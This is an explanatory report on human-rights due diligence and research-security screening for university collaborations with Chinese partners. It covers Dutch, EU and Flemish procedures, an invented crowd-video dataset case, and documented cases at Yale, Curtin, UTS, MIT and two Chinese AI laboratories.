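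Vox reports that KNAW and the research funder NWO welcomed the narrower plan but still saw a risk that it could harm academic freedom and lead to unintended discrimination. The universities would still rather take responsibility themselves, but they want the government to be clearer about dual-use research.

### What the EU adds

In its non-binding 2024 recommendation, the EU Council asks national governments to support universities with guidance and advice, which the Netherlands already did through its guidelines and its desk. The third part of the Dutch definition closely follows the EU's, except that the EU's wording on fundamental rights does not require the user of the knowledge to be a state, so it would cover the employers in the strike-prediction example. But the recommendation sets no level of risk at which a university must refuse a collaboration, and it includes no way for the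 people harmed to complain.

EU research funding has firmer limits. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, allows Chinese organisations to join many projects, but they normally have to pay their own costs. In its work programme for 2023 and 2024, the European Commission barred organisations established in China from any role in "innovation actions", the projects closest to the market. It can also restrict individual calls to the EU and selected partner countries to protect strategic assets or security, as it has done in quantum technology and space. The conditions can change with each work programme, so a team applying in December 2026 has to check the conditions for its own call. None of these conditions stops a Dutch university from working with the same Chinese partner using other funding.

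The rules could become stricter in the next programme, which runs from 2028 to 2034. The Dutch ministry supports research-security measures in both that programme and a planned European Research Area Act. It also supports a European platform for due diligence, which could save universities from each having to investigate the same Chinese institute.

### Screening the person, the institution or the project

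The Dutch bill would screen people, while the American lists screen institutions. The Dutch indicators start with the partner organisation but also cover the research subject, the funding and the likely use, so they come closest to screening the project. The invented cases below show how much it matters whether people, institutions or projects are screened.

| Case | Person | Institution | Project |
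|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted Chinese university and a Dutch team track crowds on station cameras, and a Chinese police bureau shares the cost | Passes, if the visiting researcher has a clean record | Passes | Raises concern |
| A Beihang professor who stays in Beijing studies rust on bridges with a Dutch colleague | Not screened | Fails | Probably passes |
| A postdoc from an unlisted university joins a Dutch chip laboratory while secretly reporting to a foreign intelligence service | Fails, if Dutch intelligence knows | Passes | Probably passes |

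Of these designs, only screening people has much chance of catching the postdoc, because the evidence is likely to be in intelligence files that a university cannot see. But screening intrudes on the privacy of thousands of people and does not cover colleagues who work from China. The bill's explanatory notes acknowledge that a state may put pressure on researchers after they arrive, so a clean result on arrival is weak evidence about later years.

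As in American policy, an institutional list is easier to apply and more predictable, but a project review takes account of the research itself. Project review is also the only design in which someone routinely checks what the work is for, so it is by far the best at finding human-rights risks such as the police bureau's interest in the station cameras. It makes sense to use lists to decide which partners need a closer look, review the project before deciding, and keep government screening of people for the few laboratories where access alone could do serious damage. Letschert's narrower plan would be a step in that direction. Her alternative of making universities control access themselves would reduce the burden on the state, but to catch the postdoc, universities would still need intelligence they do not have.

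## What does human-rights due diligence add to a security check?

The Dutch indicators cover whether anyone could use a project's results to violate human rights, but they give a university little help judging how serious the harm would be, how responsible it would be for that harm, or what it could do short of refusing the project. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer a method for judging all three. The principles were written with companies in mind, but Ghent University in Belgium began using a similar approach in 2017, and most Dutch universities now have some version of it.

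Under the principles, a company may include human-rights due diligence in its ordinary risk management, but only if it considers risks to the people whose rights are at stake as well as risks to itself. A university's own risks include a newspaper scandal or a lost grant. If police use its software against a minority, the harm to those people is the same whether or not the press reports it.

### The steps

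A business starts by finding out who could be harmed and how. The principles describe the aim as understanding "the specific impacts on specific people", and they recommend asking those people directly or, where that is impossible, consulting independent experts, including human rights defenders. A Dutch university would struggle to ask residents of Kashgar about a camera project, because a call might put them in danger. It could instead ask Uyghur organisations abroad or scholars who study Chinese policing. A security check has no equivalent step, because the home government decides what threatens national security.

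The business then acts on what it has found by giving someone the responsibility and the money to change the project. It tracks whether the change worked and tells outsiders what it has done, without endangering anyone. It repeats the assessment before major decisions and at intervals while the relationship lasts. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should also help put it right, for example with an apology or compensation. Research-security rules cover checking a partner before signing in some detail, but include almost nothing on remedy for people abroad.

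A business that cannot deal with every problem at once should begin with the most severe. The principles measure severity by how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope) and how hard it would be to restore them to their earlier position (irremediability). Severity normally counts for more than likelihood. Suppose one project might leak the email addresses of 50,000 commuters, and another might help police to imprison 30 people for their religion. The leak would affect far more people and may be more likely, but the university should deal with the second project first because nobody can give prisoners back the years they lose.

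### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

What a business should do also depends on how it is involved. The examples in this table are invented.

| Involvement | Example | What the university should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its researchers record prisoners' voices without their free consent | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
| It contributes to the harm | Its researchers adapt a face-recognition system for a police bureau that detains worshippers | Stop contributing, press the bureau to change, and help to put the harm right |
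| The harm is directly linked to its work through a partner | A company sells jointly developed software to the police without telling the university | Press the company to change, and consider leaving if that fails |

The distinction between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters because only contributing brings a responsibility to help remedy the harm. A university can move from being linked to contributing during a project. If the university in the last row learns about the police contract and keeps fixing bugs in the software, it is probably contributing to the harm.

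A business needs leverage to press a partner to change. The principles define leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A business with too little leverage can try to gain more, perhaps by offering training or working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after asking whether leaving would itself harm anyone's rights. The more severe the abuse, the less time it should wait. A business that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm.

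A European university has very little leverage over whether a Chinese laboratory works for the police, but plenty over what goes into their joint project. Even modest leverage requires a partner willing to talk. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that Tilburg University in the Netherlands suspended cooperation with two Israeli universities after inviting them to discuss their links with the army and concluding that dialogue was impossible. Its talks with a third, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, were going better. A Chinese laboratory might be willing to talk but unable to promise much, because it has a legal duty to support state intelligence work.

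### Do the principles apply to universities?

The principles are only advice, even for companies. They cover business enterprises of every size, sector and form of ownership, but do not explicitly classify universities as business enterprises.

Brems, a human rights lawyer who helped design Ghent's policy, argues in *Universities as human rights actors* (2026) that if we expect due diligence of corporations, we should expect it even more of universities, because they perform a public function. The policy document suggests that a public university may even share the state's duty to protect people from abuse by private parties. The argument is strongest when a university behaves like a company, for instance by licensing a patent or doing contract research, because surveillance software can do the same harm whether a university or a company sells it.

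The main argument against human-rights due diligence is that it can restrict academic freedom. A university that orders a professor to drop a co-author restricts a freedom it exists to protect, which isn't true of a company that orders an engineer to drop a customer. Human rights law also protects scientific research and everyone's right to benefit from it, so refusing a collaboration limits rights too. Some of the harm may fall on the partner's own staff, who may have few other foreign contacts. Hasselt University in Belgium includes this in its *Self-assessment collaborations on Human Rights*, which asks what the impact would be on researchers at the partner institution.

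Dutch universities mostly apply their rules to agreements that the institution signs and leave individual collaborations to the researcher. Annelien Bredenoord, president of Erasmus University Rotterdam, said that academic freedom "has limits when fundamental human rights are at stake" (DutchNews.nl, 2025), but the freeze she was defending covered institutional ties and exchange programmes. At Radboud University, individual researchers may keep working with a partner after the university has cut its own ties. This is a reasonable way to protect academic freedom but a poor guide to harm, because harm depends on what the partner receives, regardless of who signed the agreement.

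### When anyone can read the result

The principles fit published knowledge badly, because a university cannot take back a paper the way a manufacturer can stop supplying a customer. In addition, the principles cover harm linked to a business through its relationships, but a police force that downloads a paper has no relationship with the university that produced it.

If the team will publish everything, screening a partner does little to keep the paper from the police, who can read it even if the team gives up the collaboration. But a partner usually gets more than the paper. It may get months of training, unpublished data, working code and someone to ask when the code fails, as well as the prestige of a foreign university's name.

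The opposite argument is that publication calls for more care because nobody can reverse it. A university can accept both arguments if it separates what every reader will get from what only the partner will get. For the published part, the partner's record hardly matters, and the university should ask whether the method or dataset is safe to publish. For the rest, it needs to know a great deal about the partner. It has to do most of this checking while the team is still choosing its topic and data, because its leverage falls sharply once the partner has a copy. Afterwards, it should track the partner's publications, patents and police contracts, since it cannot track every reader of a paper.

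### The Flemish assessment

Ghent's policy grew out of a dispute about Israel. In 2015 a university advisory body was considering an agreement with an Israeli institution while many of Ghent's academics were calling for a boycott. The body's members opposed singling out one country but thought a partner's human rights record was relevant, so they asked Brems to propose a test for every international partner. The policy took effect at the start of 2017. Ghent refuses any project that is likely to harm human rights and any partner with a record of serious violations. If the initial questions about a new or renewed collaboration reveal a concern, a committee that covers both human rights and dual-use research examines the case, according to Ghent University (2024).

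The five Flemish universities adopted a common version through their umbrella body. VLIR's *Recommendations for implementing a human rights assessments at the Flemish universities* (2019) are not binding, and they apply mainly to agreements that a university or one of its departments signs. The researcher or a support office does the first check, using a list of warning signs:

- The partner is a police force, an army or another security service.
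- The partner is a government agency in a country with a poor human rights record.
- The partner is an academic institution with very close ties to such a body.
- Someone might use the knowledge, equipment or results to violate human rights.

A warning sign is a reason to look further. If doubts remain, the researcher passes the case to the university's human rights contact point, which can consult embassies, UN bodies, human rights organisations and colleagues who know the partner. The university then talks to the partner and may change the project, remove the partner or withdraw.

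VLIR counts any human-rights violation within the project, but it counts a partner's past violations only if they were serious or systematic. A partner with such a record is a problem even if the project has nothing to do with those violations. VLIR's examples include state bodies that have imprisoned minorities in "re-education camps". Under this rule, a study of bird migration with the Xinjiang police would be as unacceptable as a study of face recognition, whereas in a security check the harmless subject would count in the project's favour.

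This goes further than the UN principles, which cover harm linked to a business's own operations, products or services. It is easy to defend in the case of the Xinjiang police, who might use the university's name to look respectable, but harder for some of VLIR's other examples, which include universities that regularly dismiss staff for criticising government policy. Applying that example strictly could exclude Chinese universities that do no police work.

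VLIR also lets a university continue with a problematic partner if this would help human rights more than it harms them and the university monitors the results. The presence of foreigners might discourage abuse, for example, or strengthen moderates within the partner institution. Under the UN principles, doing good does not make up for failing to respect rights. The two approaches conflict if a university tries to justify harm to Uyghurs by pointing to a better cancer test for everyone else, but they agree if the people at risk are the ones who benefit.

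There is little evidence on how Flemish universities would treat a Chinese laboratory. Brems and Vandenhole (2026) report in *Human rights screening* that, outside Ghent, the human rights committees have so far dealt only with Israeli partners. The universities share one set of recommendations but reached very different decisions. Ghent decided to end its collaboration with Israeli partners in 13 European-funded projects, KU Leuven let its ongoing collaborations continue, and the University of Antwerp sometimes went ahead against its committee's advice. Ghent's refusals since 2017 have almost always been based on the partner's record and seldom on the project. This could mean that harmful projects are rare, or that committees find it easier to look up a partner's past than to predict how someone will use a result.

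### Dutch and other procedures

Many other universities adopted procedures after the protests over Gaza. The survey in *Human Rights Screening of University Partners* (Brems and Vandenhole, 2026) lists nine Dutch universities with a human rights policy or screening mechanism. It also mentions the University of Helsinki, where applicants for research funding must use a risk assessment tool. It lists no British universities, and Brems and Vandenhole note that British protesters concentrated on investments. British academics can still use the rights questions in the Trusted Research guidance.

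Maastricht University's *UM Human Rights Due Diligence Assessment Framework* (2026) describes one of the more detailed procedures. A committee of five, including an ethicist, first looks for serious signs of international crimes or serious human rights violations in the partner's country. It examines the partner itself only if it finds such signs. This spares staff from investigating every university in Norway, but it could miss a European company that sells cameras to the Xinjiang police. To cover such cases, staff, students and outsiders can also report a concern about any partner.

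The committee advises the executive board, which makes the decision. Before deciding, the board shows the committee's findings to the partner and lets it reply. A university often cannot do this in a security case if the evidence comes from an intelligence service. If the board rejects the committee's advice, it must give reasons. If it ends a partnership, the break normally lasts at least a year.

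Maastricht has separate committees for human rights and knowledge security because they need different experts. About half of its knowledge security cases concern the hiring of individuals, which is outside the human rights committee's remit. But staff take both kinds of question to the same office, and the same ethicist sits on both committees. The University of Antwerp uses one committee for everything, according to its *Defence-related research*, and Leiden University (2026) plans to consider human rights and knowledge security together. A shared office with separate experts seems the better design, because a single committee full of export-control specialists could easily give human rights only cursory attention.

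Eindhoven University of Technology's security policy shows how much such a policy can leave out. It restricts work with certain institutions in China, Russia and Iran because Dutch intelligence reports name those countries as seeking sensitive knowledge. The university has ended several collaborations with Chinese partners over military ties or EU sanctions, according to Cursor's *TU/e ends several collaborations with China*. Staff regularly ask why the policy does not cover Israel. The university's knowledge security manager, Stefan Vermaat, called the question fair and said a separate committee on responsible collaborations would take a broader view.

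Dutch committees have also begun to examine Chinese partners. In March 2025 the University of Amsterdam decided that its agreement with the China Scholarship Council, a state body that pays for Chinese students to study abroad, could continue only with new safeguards. According to the university's *UvA follows committee's advice on three international collaborations* (2025), these had to protect academic freedom, knowledge security, data privacy and the safety of the doctoral candidates. A security check considers the risks such a student might pose, while the Amsterdam committee also considered risks to the student, such as a sponsor that might punish dissent.

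Voxweb's *After Israel, now China too is under close scrutiny* (2025) reported that a Radboud University committee was reviewing four partnerships in mainland China and two in Hong Kong in late 2025. The committee considers whether a collaboration contributes to serious and systematic violations and whether it compromises the integrity of the university's own teaching and research (Radboud University, *Partnerships Advisory Committee*). Human Rights Watch (2024) had urged foreign universities to review their Hong Kong partnerships regularly and suspend any that would make them complicit in abuses.

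Erasmus's executive board has designated China as a sensitive context. ACSC (2026), the university's advisory committee on sensitive collaborations, found in a review of its first two years that staff rarely consider these risks outside the contexts the board has named. It also found that the university largely lacks an overview of its own collaborations, and the committee can't assess partnerships it hasn't been told about.

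### Contract clauses

A university that discovers abuse halfway through a project may have no contractual right to leave. Ghent therefore adds a clause that lets either side end the agreement if the other is involved in serious human rights violations. Maastricht's board has decided to include a similar clause in all contracts, and its lawyers are working out which types of contract it suits. VLIR also suggests setting out the procedure, with a warning, time for the partner to reply and a reminder before any sanction.

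A clause that stops future cooperation does not recover the data or code the partner already has. A data-sharing contract should therefore also limit how the partner may use the data, forbid passing it to the police and require the partner to delete it when the contract ends. The university would struggle to enforce these terms against a state body in a Chinese court. They are useful mainly because a partner's refusal to sign them reveals something about its plans.

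### Human rights on government lists

The US Entity List is the clearest example of a government using a trade list partly for human rights. In 2023, the Commerce Department made explicit in its rules that protecting human rights abroad is one of the foreign policy interests that can justify adding an entity to the list. The department needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to add one.

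In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 organisations to its Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region, including a police college. The other eight were companies, among them the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The department accused all 28 of involvement in mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance.

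An entry like this is a strong reason to look closely at a partner, since officials had to agree that there was evidence. But the public notice gave one general reason for all 28, so a screener can't tell from it whether a company designed a system to recognise Uyghur faces, sold ordinary cameras to a police station or did something in between. Those cases call for different decisions about a joint project.

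Different lists can also name the same company for different reasons. The Pentagon lists CloudWalk as a Chinese military company on grounds that did not include police use, while the company went onto the Entity List in 2020 over Xinjiang. A screener who read only the Pentagon's reasons would miss the accusation most relevant to human rights.

Removal from a list can be even less informative. In 2020 the Commerce Department listed the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's police ministry, over abuses in Xinjiang. It removed the institute in November 2023, the same week that President Biden met Xi Jinping in California and China promised to act against the ingredients of fentanyl. China had complained that the listing obstructed cooperation on drugs, and American officials defended the removal as part of that bargain. They did not announce that the institute had changed its conduct.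 The removal ended a licence requirement for exporters but did not resolve the original accusation of abuses.

It therefore makes sense to search old versions of the lists. The University of California tells its reviewers to look for organisations accused of human rights violations or "previously restricted". Never having been listed is weak evidence of a clean record, since China has thousands of local police bureaus and the United States has listed only a small number of them. Diplomacy also affects whom the United States lists, so a government whose cooperation it needs may avoid listings for similar abuses.

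European sanctions can affect a British or Dutch university more directly. In March 2021 the EU and Britain imposed sanctions over human rights abuses on the police bureau of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs towns and farms in the region. Such sanctions forbid people in Europe to give the target money or other economic resources, whatever the research is about.

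### A crowd-analysis dataset

Suppose a Dutch team has 300 hours of overhead video from railway stations and football grounds. The team has marked each person's path, who is walking with whom, and who other people seem to be following. It uses the dataset to train software that predicts dangerous crowd crushes. A laboratory at a Chinese provincial university asks for a copy, says it works on station safety, and offers its own footage in return.

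The request passes a security check. Neither the laboratory nor its university is on any list, the university has no defence laboratory, the dataset needs no export licence, and both sides intend to publish. European data protection law restricts sending footage of identifiable people to China, so the team blurs the faces. This protects Dutch passengers but not people in Chinese crowds, who may later walk past cameras running software trained on the data.

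A human-rights assessment starts with those people. They include demonstrators, worshippers and petitioners who travel to a city to complain about local officials. A team member who reads Chinese finds that two of the laboratory's papers acknowledge a provincial police grant for early warning of "mass incidents", an official term that covers protests. Under the Flemish indicators, both the police tie and the risk of misuse would send the case to the contact point.

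The harm could be severe because police might detain people they identify as organisers, the software could cover every large crowd in the province, and the team could never recall its files. The assessment also shows that most of the danger comes from identifying whom other people follow. That information barely helps to predict a crush, which depends mainly on how many people are in a space and which way they are moving, but it would greatly help police pick out the leader of a march.

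If the laboratory secretly used the data to build a police tool, the harm would be directly linked to the team's work. If the team had read about the grant and then marked more leaders at the laboratory's request, it would be contributing to the harm.

The team has nearly all its leverage before it sends anything. It could keep the video in the Netherlands, run the laboratory's program on its own computers and send back only the accuracy scores. Alternatively, it could send counts of people per square metre and their average direction, without individual paths. Either would serve most research on crowd crushes, and the second might save lives in Chinese stations. A contract that forbids police use is worth adding, but it is a weak safeguard by itself because the team cannot inspect the laboratory. If the laboratory insists on the leader markings, the team should refuse.

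Refusing would achieve little if the team planned to put the full dataset online, since a police contractor could download it. In that case, the team should remove the leader markings from the public version too. If instead a railway company paid for the laboratory's work and the laboratory's papers were all about exits and barriers, it would be reasonable to send individual paths without the leader markings, provided the team checked the laboratory's new papers and contracts from time to time.

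Many of these university procedures might never examine the request. The systematic Flemish assessment applies if the university signs a data-sharing agreement, but not if two professors exchange files informally. At Maastricht, the only check on a project between individual academics is a voluntary self-assessment. Voxweb's *To collaborate with Israel or China or not* (2025) uses almost this case, a researcher who wants to share a dataset, as an example of a choice Radboud leaves to the individual. The researcher can ask for a guided discussion but does not have to justify the decision to anyone. Universities could cover many of these cases by requiring an institutional signature before anyone sends an unpublished dataset about people to an outside laboratory. Researchers could still write papers with anyone they liked.

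## What happened when research reached Chinese surveillance?

The crowd-analysis case was an invented example, but journalists, human rights groups and universities have documented several real ones. In some, documents show that Chinese police used particular samples, data or methods from a foreign researcher. In others, the evidence shows only that the partner also did surveillance work, which is a reason to worry about the partnership but doesn't prove that anyone used the research for surveillance.

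Of the five cases below, only the Yale University case has public proof that the material was used, and the police used it in their own research. No one has publicly traced a university's work in any of the five cases to the arrest of a particular person.

### DNA samples at Yale

Kenneth Kidd, a Yale geneticist, studied DNA markers that indicate where a person's ancestors came from, but he lacked data on China. In 2010 China's police ministry paid for him to visit Beijing, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale geneticist provided data used for Chinese surveillance of Uighurs* (2019), which summarised a New York Times investigation. In 2014 Li Caixia, the chief forensic physician at the ministry's Institute of Forensic Science, spent eleven months in Kidd's laboratory, according to The New Journal's *The Researcher’s Responsibility* (2019).

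Li supplied samples from Uyghurs and other minorities, which let Kidd test his set of 55 markers on those groups. In return, Kidd gave the institute DNA extracts, eventually totaling 2,266 samples from 46 populations, according to Mark Munsterhjelm of the University of Windsor in *Forensic Colonialism* (Global Dialogue, 2024). Samples from other populations were useful to the police because a marker can distinguish Uyghurs only if its frequency differs in other groups.

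The evidence that police used Kidd's samples comes from their own publications. Just Security's *Scientists Are Aiding Apartheid in China* describes a 2017 patent application in which the institute's researchers used hundreds of them. In a 2018 paper, scientists from the ministry, the Chinese military and a Xinjiang police bureau tested 27 ancestry markers on 957 Uyghurs, thousands of other people and Kidd's 2,266 samples. The institute already held a 2014 patent for a test that classifies unidentified DNA as Han Chinese, Tibetan or Uyghur.

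The National Counterintelligence and Security Center goes further, saying that the police used a US professor's genetic data to profile Uyghurs and that the data helped build a database for tracking dissidents. The patent application and the 2018 paper support the first claim better than the second. An ancestry test can suggest that blood at a crime scene came from a Uyghur, but to identify the person, police need a DNA profile of that person or a relative, which samples from Brazil or Africa cannot provide.

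Kidd told NPR that Li had said every donor gave signed, informed consent, according to a transcript published by KGOU. Kidd also said that he had done nothing wrong and that the work took place before much of the world knew what was happening in Xinjiang. His point about timing is fair for the mass collection of DNA there, which received wide coverage only later. But newspapers had reported on the 2009 riots in Xinjiang and the crackdown that followed, according to The New Journal. Kidd had also co-written a 1997 paper urging geneticists to "learn as much as possible" about the populations they studied. Above all, he knew that his partner was the police. Few Uyghurs could safely refuse a police officer who asked for blood, so the police's word was poor evidence of consent.

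After the New York Times published its investigation in February 2019, the dean of Yale's medical school said "we are looking into this." Kidd told NPR that he had stopped working with the ministry and asked it to stop using his samples, but received no reply. Yale's policy allowed staff to share data without names where appropriate. Removing names protects individual donors, but a test for Uyghur ancestry can harm the whole group. By 2021 Yale wanted to examine any project that carried its name, lasted several years or might damage its reputation, according to Yale Daily News' *University takes tentative approach to Chinese collaboration* (2021).

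A university could have caught this case by asking who employed Li, since a police partner is the first warning sign on the Flemish universities' list. The Entity List would not have helped in 2014, because it included the institute only from 2020 to 2023. Screening Li would not have protected the data that Kidd had already made freely available online.

### Published research on minorities

Journals have since retracted several papers that involved Chinese police. In 2021, two Springer Nature journals withdrew two studies of Uyghur DNA that named Li as an author, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*. The Intercept (2021) reported that at least nine of the *Human Genetics* paper's 30 authors worked for police departments or police academies. The paper's nearly 40,000 DNA profiles, with no names attached, stayed in a German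 online database that anyone could search.

Editors could sometimes have spotted the problem from the list of authors. Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020) describes a DNA paper with three authors from the police bureau of Karamay, a city in Xinjiang. The United States had put the bureau on the Entity List in October 2019. In February 2024 another journal retracted more than a dozen genetic studies of Chinese minorities, and more than 50 papers elsewhere were reportedly still under investigation (Sankaran, 2024, *Journal retracts over dozen ‘unethical’ genetic studies conducted in China*). Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Radio Free Asia (2024) that journals had probably known the background to such work.

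These retractions are good evidence that Chinese police do research on minorities and that journals doubted whether the donors had consented. They do not show that the police used anything from a foreign university.

The best-known face-recognition case involved Curtin University in Western Australia. In 2018 Wanquan Liu, a computer scientist there, and colleagues at Chinese universities published *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*. They had photographed 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for ethnic minorities, and looked for the parts of the face that best revealed ethnicity. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, reported in *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* that the best region, which covers the eyes, nose and mouth, gave the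 right answer 78% of the time. Random guessing among the three groups would be right about a third of the time.

The Chinese government funded the study, which described face recognition as having "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security", as Needham reported for Reuters. The paper became widely known in May 2019, when graduate student Os Keyes posted about it on Twitter. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation's *Four Corners* programme then reported concerns that the Uyghur students had not consented.

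Curtin concluded in August 2021 that Liu had not obtained informed consent or the required ethics approval. The authors had given the publisher, Wiley, an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University, but it was dated two months after they submitted the paper. Their consent form did not tell the students that the study would try to identify ethnicity. Liu had declined to answer some of the allegations, resigned and moved to Sun Yat-sen University in China.

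Curtin asked Wiley to retract the paper. Wiley had defended it in 2019, arguing that the paper was about a technology and not its applications, and that the field benefited from studying non-white faces. *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), a note Wiley published under the same title as the paper, says that Curtin neither knew about the study nor approved it. As of March 2024, the journal had attached only a formal warning to the paper. The updated warning, *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024), says that the authors dated their photographs to 2014 but that images from the same collection had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper. The engineering society IEEE retracted a separate study based on the same faces because the database no longer existed and its authors would not say whether they had consent.

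IPVM reports that Chinese police widely use software that alerts them when a camera films someone who looks Uyghur, and that Huawei, Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision have all offered such software. Needham describes the Curtin study as helping Chinese software identify Uyghurs better. A Western academic therefore worked on a technique the police wanted, which is more troubling than having a partner with police customers, but neither Needham nor IPVM identifies a police system that used the study's technique.

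Checking the partner would have helped little because the danger was in the research question. Anyone at Curtin who had read a one-paragraph description of the project should have stopped it, but Liu took part informally, without a contract, and Curtin says it did not know. An ethics review would probably have caught the problem, but Liu did not apply for one. The university could then have found the study only by searching its staff's publications, when it was too late to withdraw the method.

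### A video project in Sydney

The University of Technology Sydney had contracts with its partner, the state defence group CETC, and had assessed the risks. University of Technology Sydney (2019) valued the partnership at about A$10 million over five years, half the maximum that Joske gives. Of the five projects, three dealt with high-speed wireless technology and one with indoor robots. The remaining one, Project 3, began in March 2018 and developed ways to analyse video for "public security".

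On 1 May 2019 the *Financial Times* asked the university about a forthcoming Human Rights Watch report on an app that police in Xinjiang used for mass surveillance. A CETC subsidiary had supplied the system. That September the university published a summary of its own review, a rare public account by a university of what its checks had missed. Its risk assessment for Project 3 had found risks, but none specific to what Human Rights Watch later reported. The reviewers also found CETC's ownership, structure and governance opaque. In 2014, when talks began, the Australian government was encouraging such partnerships (University of Technology Sydney).

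The university concluded that its research could not have contributed to the Xinjiang system, because police were already using the system before February 2018. This is a good argument about the original app, but CETC could still have used the research in a later version or another product. On that question, the university relied on CETC's assurance that it had not used any of the joint research in products. CETC had an obvious interest in saying so, and the university had no independent way to check. The evidence therefore shows that CETC did surveillance work and that one project was close to that work, but not that CETC used the results.

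The reviewers recommended stopping Project 3 because of "current concerns about potential future use". They also recommended finishing two other projects within weeks and seeking an early end to the remaining two, which were waiting for export-control decisions. Joske wrote that the partnership continued after the review, but by October the university had no plans for further work with CETC (University of Technology Sydney).

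Export controls did not catch the video project. The university had submitted its projects to the defence department where the law required it, but the department's job was to control defence technology, not to protect people in Xinjiang. Two of the reviewers' recommendations could have worked: examining a partner's subsidiaries in more detail and regularly reassessing long partnerships. Asking CETC which police forces would use the video analysis would have been quicker, since the project was about public security.

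### MIT and its sponsors

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Chinese partners were companies that paid for research. In February 2018, MIT announced an alliance with the computer-vision company SenseTime, whose founder, Xiao'ou Tang, has a doctorate from MIT (MIT News' *MIT and SenseTime announce effort to advance artificial intelligence research*). That June, MIT's computer science laboratory signed a five-year agreement with the speech company iFlytek (MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*). iFlytek's money helped pay for three projects, on health care, speech recognition and "more human-like AI".

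Evidence of iFlytek's police work was already public. *Risky partner*, a Reuters investigation (Harney, 2019), found a May 2016 procurement notice naming an iFlytek subsidiary as the supplier of 25 "voiceprint" systems to police in the Xinjiang city of Kashgar. A voiceprint records the distinctive features of a voice so that software can recognise the speaker. In May 2017 another subsidiary announced an agreement with Xinjiang's prison administration to work on interpreting speech and translating legal documents.

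Harney found 31 more documents naming the first subsidiary as a supplier of voiceprint products or services to the ministry and 25 police departments across China. The ministry and eight of the departments confirmed they had used iFlytek's voiceprint technology. Harney could not confirm that the company had delivered the Kashgar order and found no evidence that the universities had helped create technology for iFlytek or that anyone intended their work for Xinjiang.

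MIT told Reuters in June 2019 that it had considered the concerns and decided to continue, because it could publish all the results and did not expect the research to have immediate applications. Randall Davis, who led the health work, added that iFlytek had not sent anyone to his laboratory and had no exclusive access to his results. These facts make it much less likely that iFlytek gained any technical knowledge unavailable to its competitors. But MIT's name still gave the company prestige, and speech recognition was much closer than the health project to what iFlytek sold to the police.

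In spring 2019, MIT cut ties with the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE and introduced a new review process for international collaborations (Evertiq, *MIT latest to cut ties with Huawei, ZTE*). After the United States added iFlytek and SenseTime to the Entity List in October 2019, MIT said it would review its relationships with the listed organisations and change them as necessary (Caixin Global, *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company*, 2019). It ended its agreement with iFlytek in February 2020 after a review under tighter rules, according to The Washington Times (2020), citing *Wired*. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, said the university took concerns about security and human rights very seriously.

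The main evidence against SenseTime is the US government's accusation, which the company denied. It told The Wire China that nobody had ever applied its technology to "any unethical practices" (*Banned But Not Broken*, 2020). There is no proof from either relationship that police used MIT's research.

Neither company was on the Entity List when MIT signed the agreements in 2018, but a search of Chinese procurement notices under the names of iFlytek's subsidiaries would have found the two-year-old Kashgar order. Other universities did not make that search either. York University in Toronto, which took $1.5 million from iFlytek in 2015, told Reuters it was unaware of the company's business in Xinjiang. The Kashgar notice did not yet exist when York took the money, so York could have found it only by checking again during the relationship.

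### The 2025 report on two laboratories

On 8 December 2025 the consultancy Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group that paid for the research, published *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*. It covers two state-backed institutions, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). It is based on a search of tens of thousands of publications, grant records and institutional documents from 2020 to 2025, according to The Spectator's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025).

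NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reports 11,000 papers from the two laboratories between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with co-authors outside China. The Spectator and Fox News described these 3,000 as papers with Western researchers, but co-authors outside China could also include researchers in Singapore or Japan. The figure covers joint work on any subject, so it does not show how much of that work had a use in surveillance.

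American public agencies funded some of the research. The Human Rights Foundation's press release *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) lists 13 acknowledgements of the National Science Foundation in connection with SAIRI, three of the National Institutes of Health and one of the Office of Naval Research. The Spectator reports 106 acknowledgements of the National Science Foundation across the papers studied. Even if each came from a different joint paper, those papers would make up less than 4% of the 3,000.

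The evidence of association is strong, especially for SAIRI. Lu Jun, its director since 2020, is a senior CETC scientist. SAIRI also works with a police ministry research institute that specialises in technical surveillance and digital forensics, and in 2024 SAIRI signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime. Zhejiang Lab also works with CETC and has six partner institutes in the Chinese military.

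The evidence about the joint projects is more mixed. Carnegie Mellon researchers worked with Zhejiang Lab on tracking several moving objects through a video, which has an obvious use in watching crowds. The press release describes AlphaTracker, a joint project of SAIRI, MIT and Johns Hopkins, as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". AlphaTracker is a tool for studying animal behaviour, which the release does not mention. Someone might adapt it to follow people, but a reader of the release could easily think it was designed for that.

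Strategy Risks said in a statement quoted by Fox News that the collaborations "facilitated human rights abuses". The Human Rights Foundation's release says more carefully that they "risk enabling" such abuses, which fits the published evidence better. The report itself says the risk comes from the laboratories' ties to state defence bodies and "not from the scientific framing of the projects themselves". Co-authorship and grant records can establish those ties, but showing that the research was used would have required something like the patent application in the Yale case, or a police contract for a system that runs the jointly developed code.

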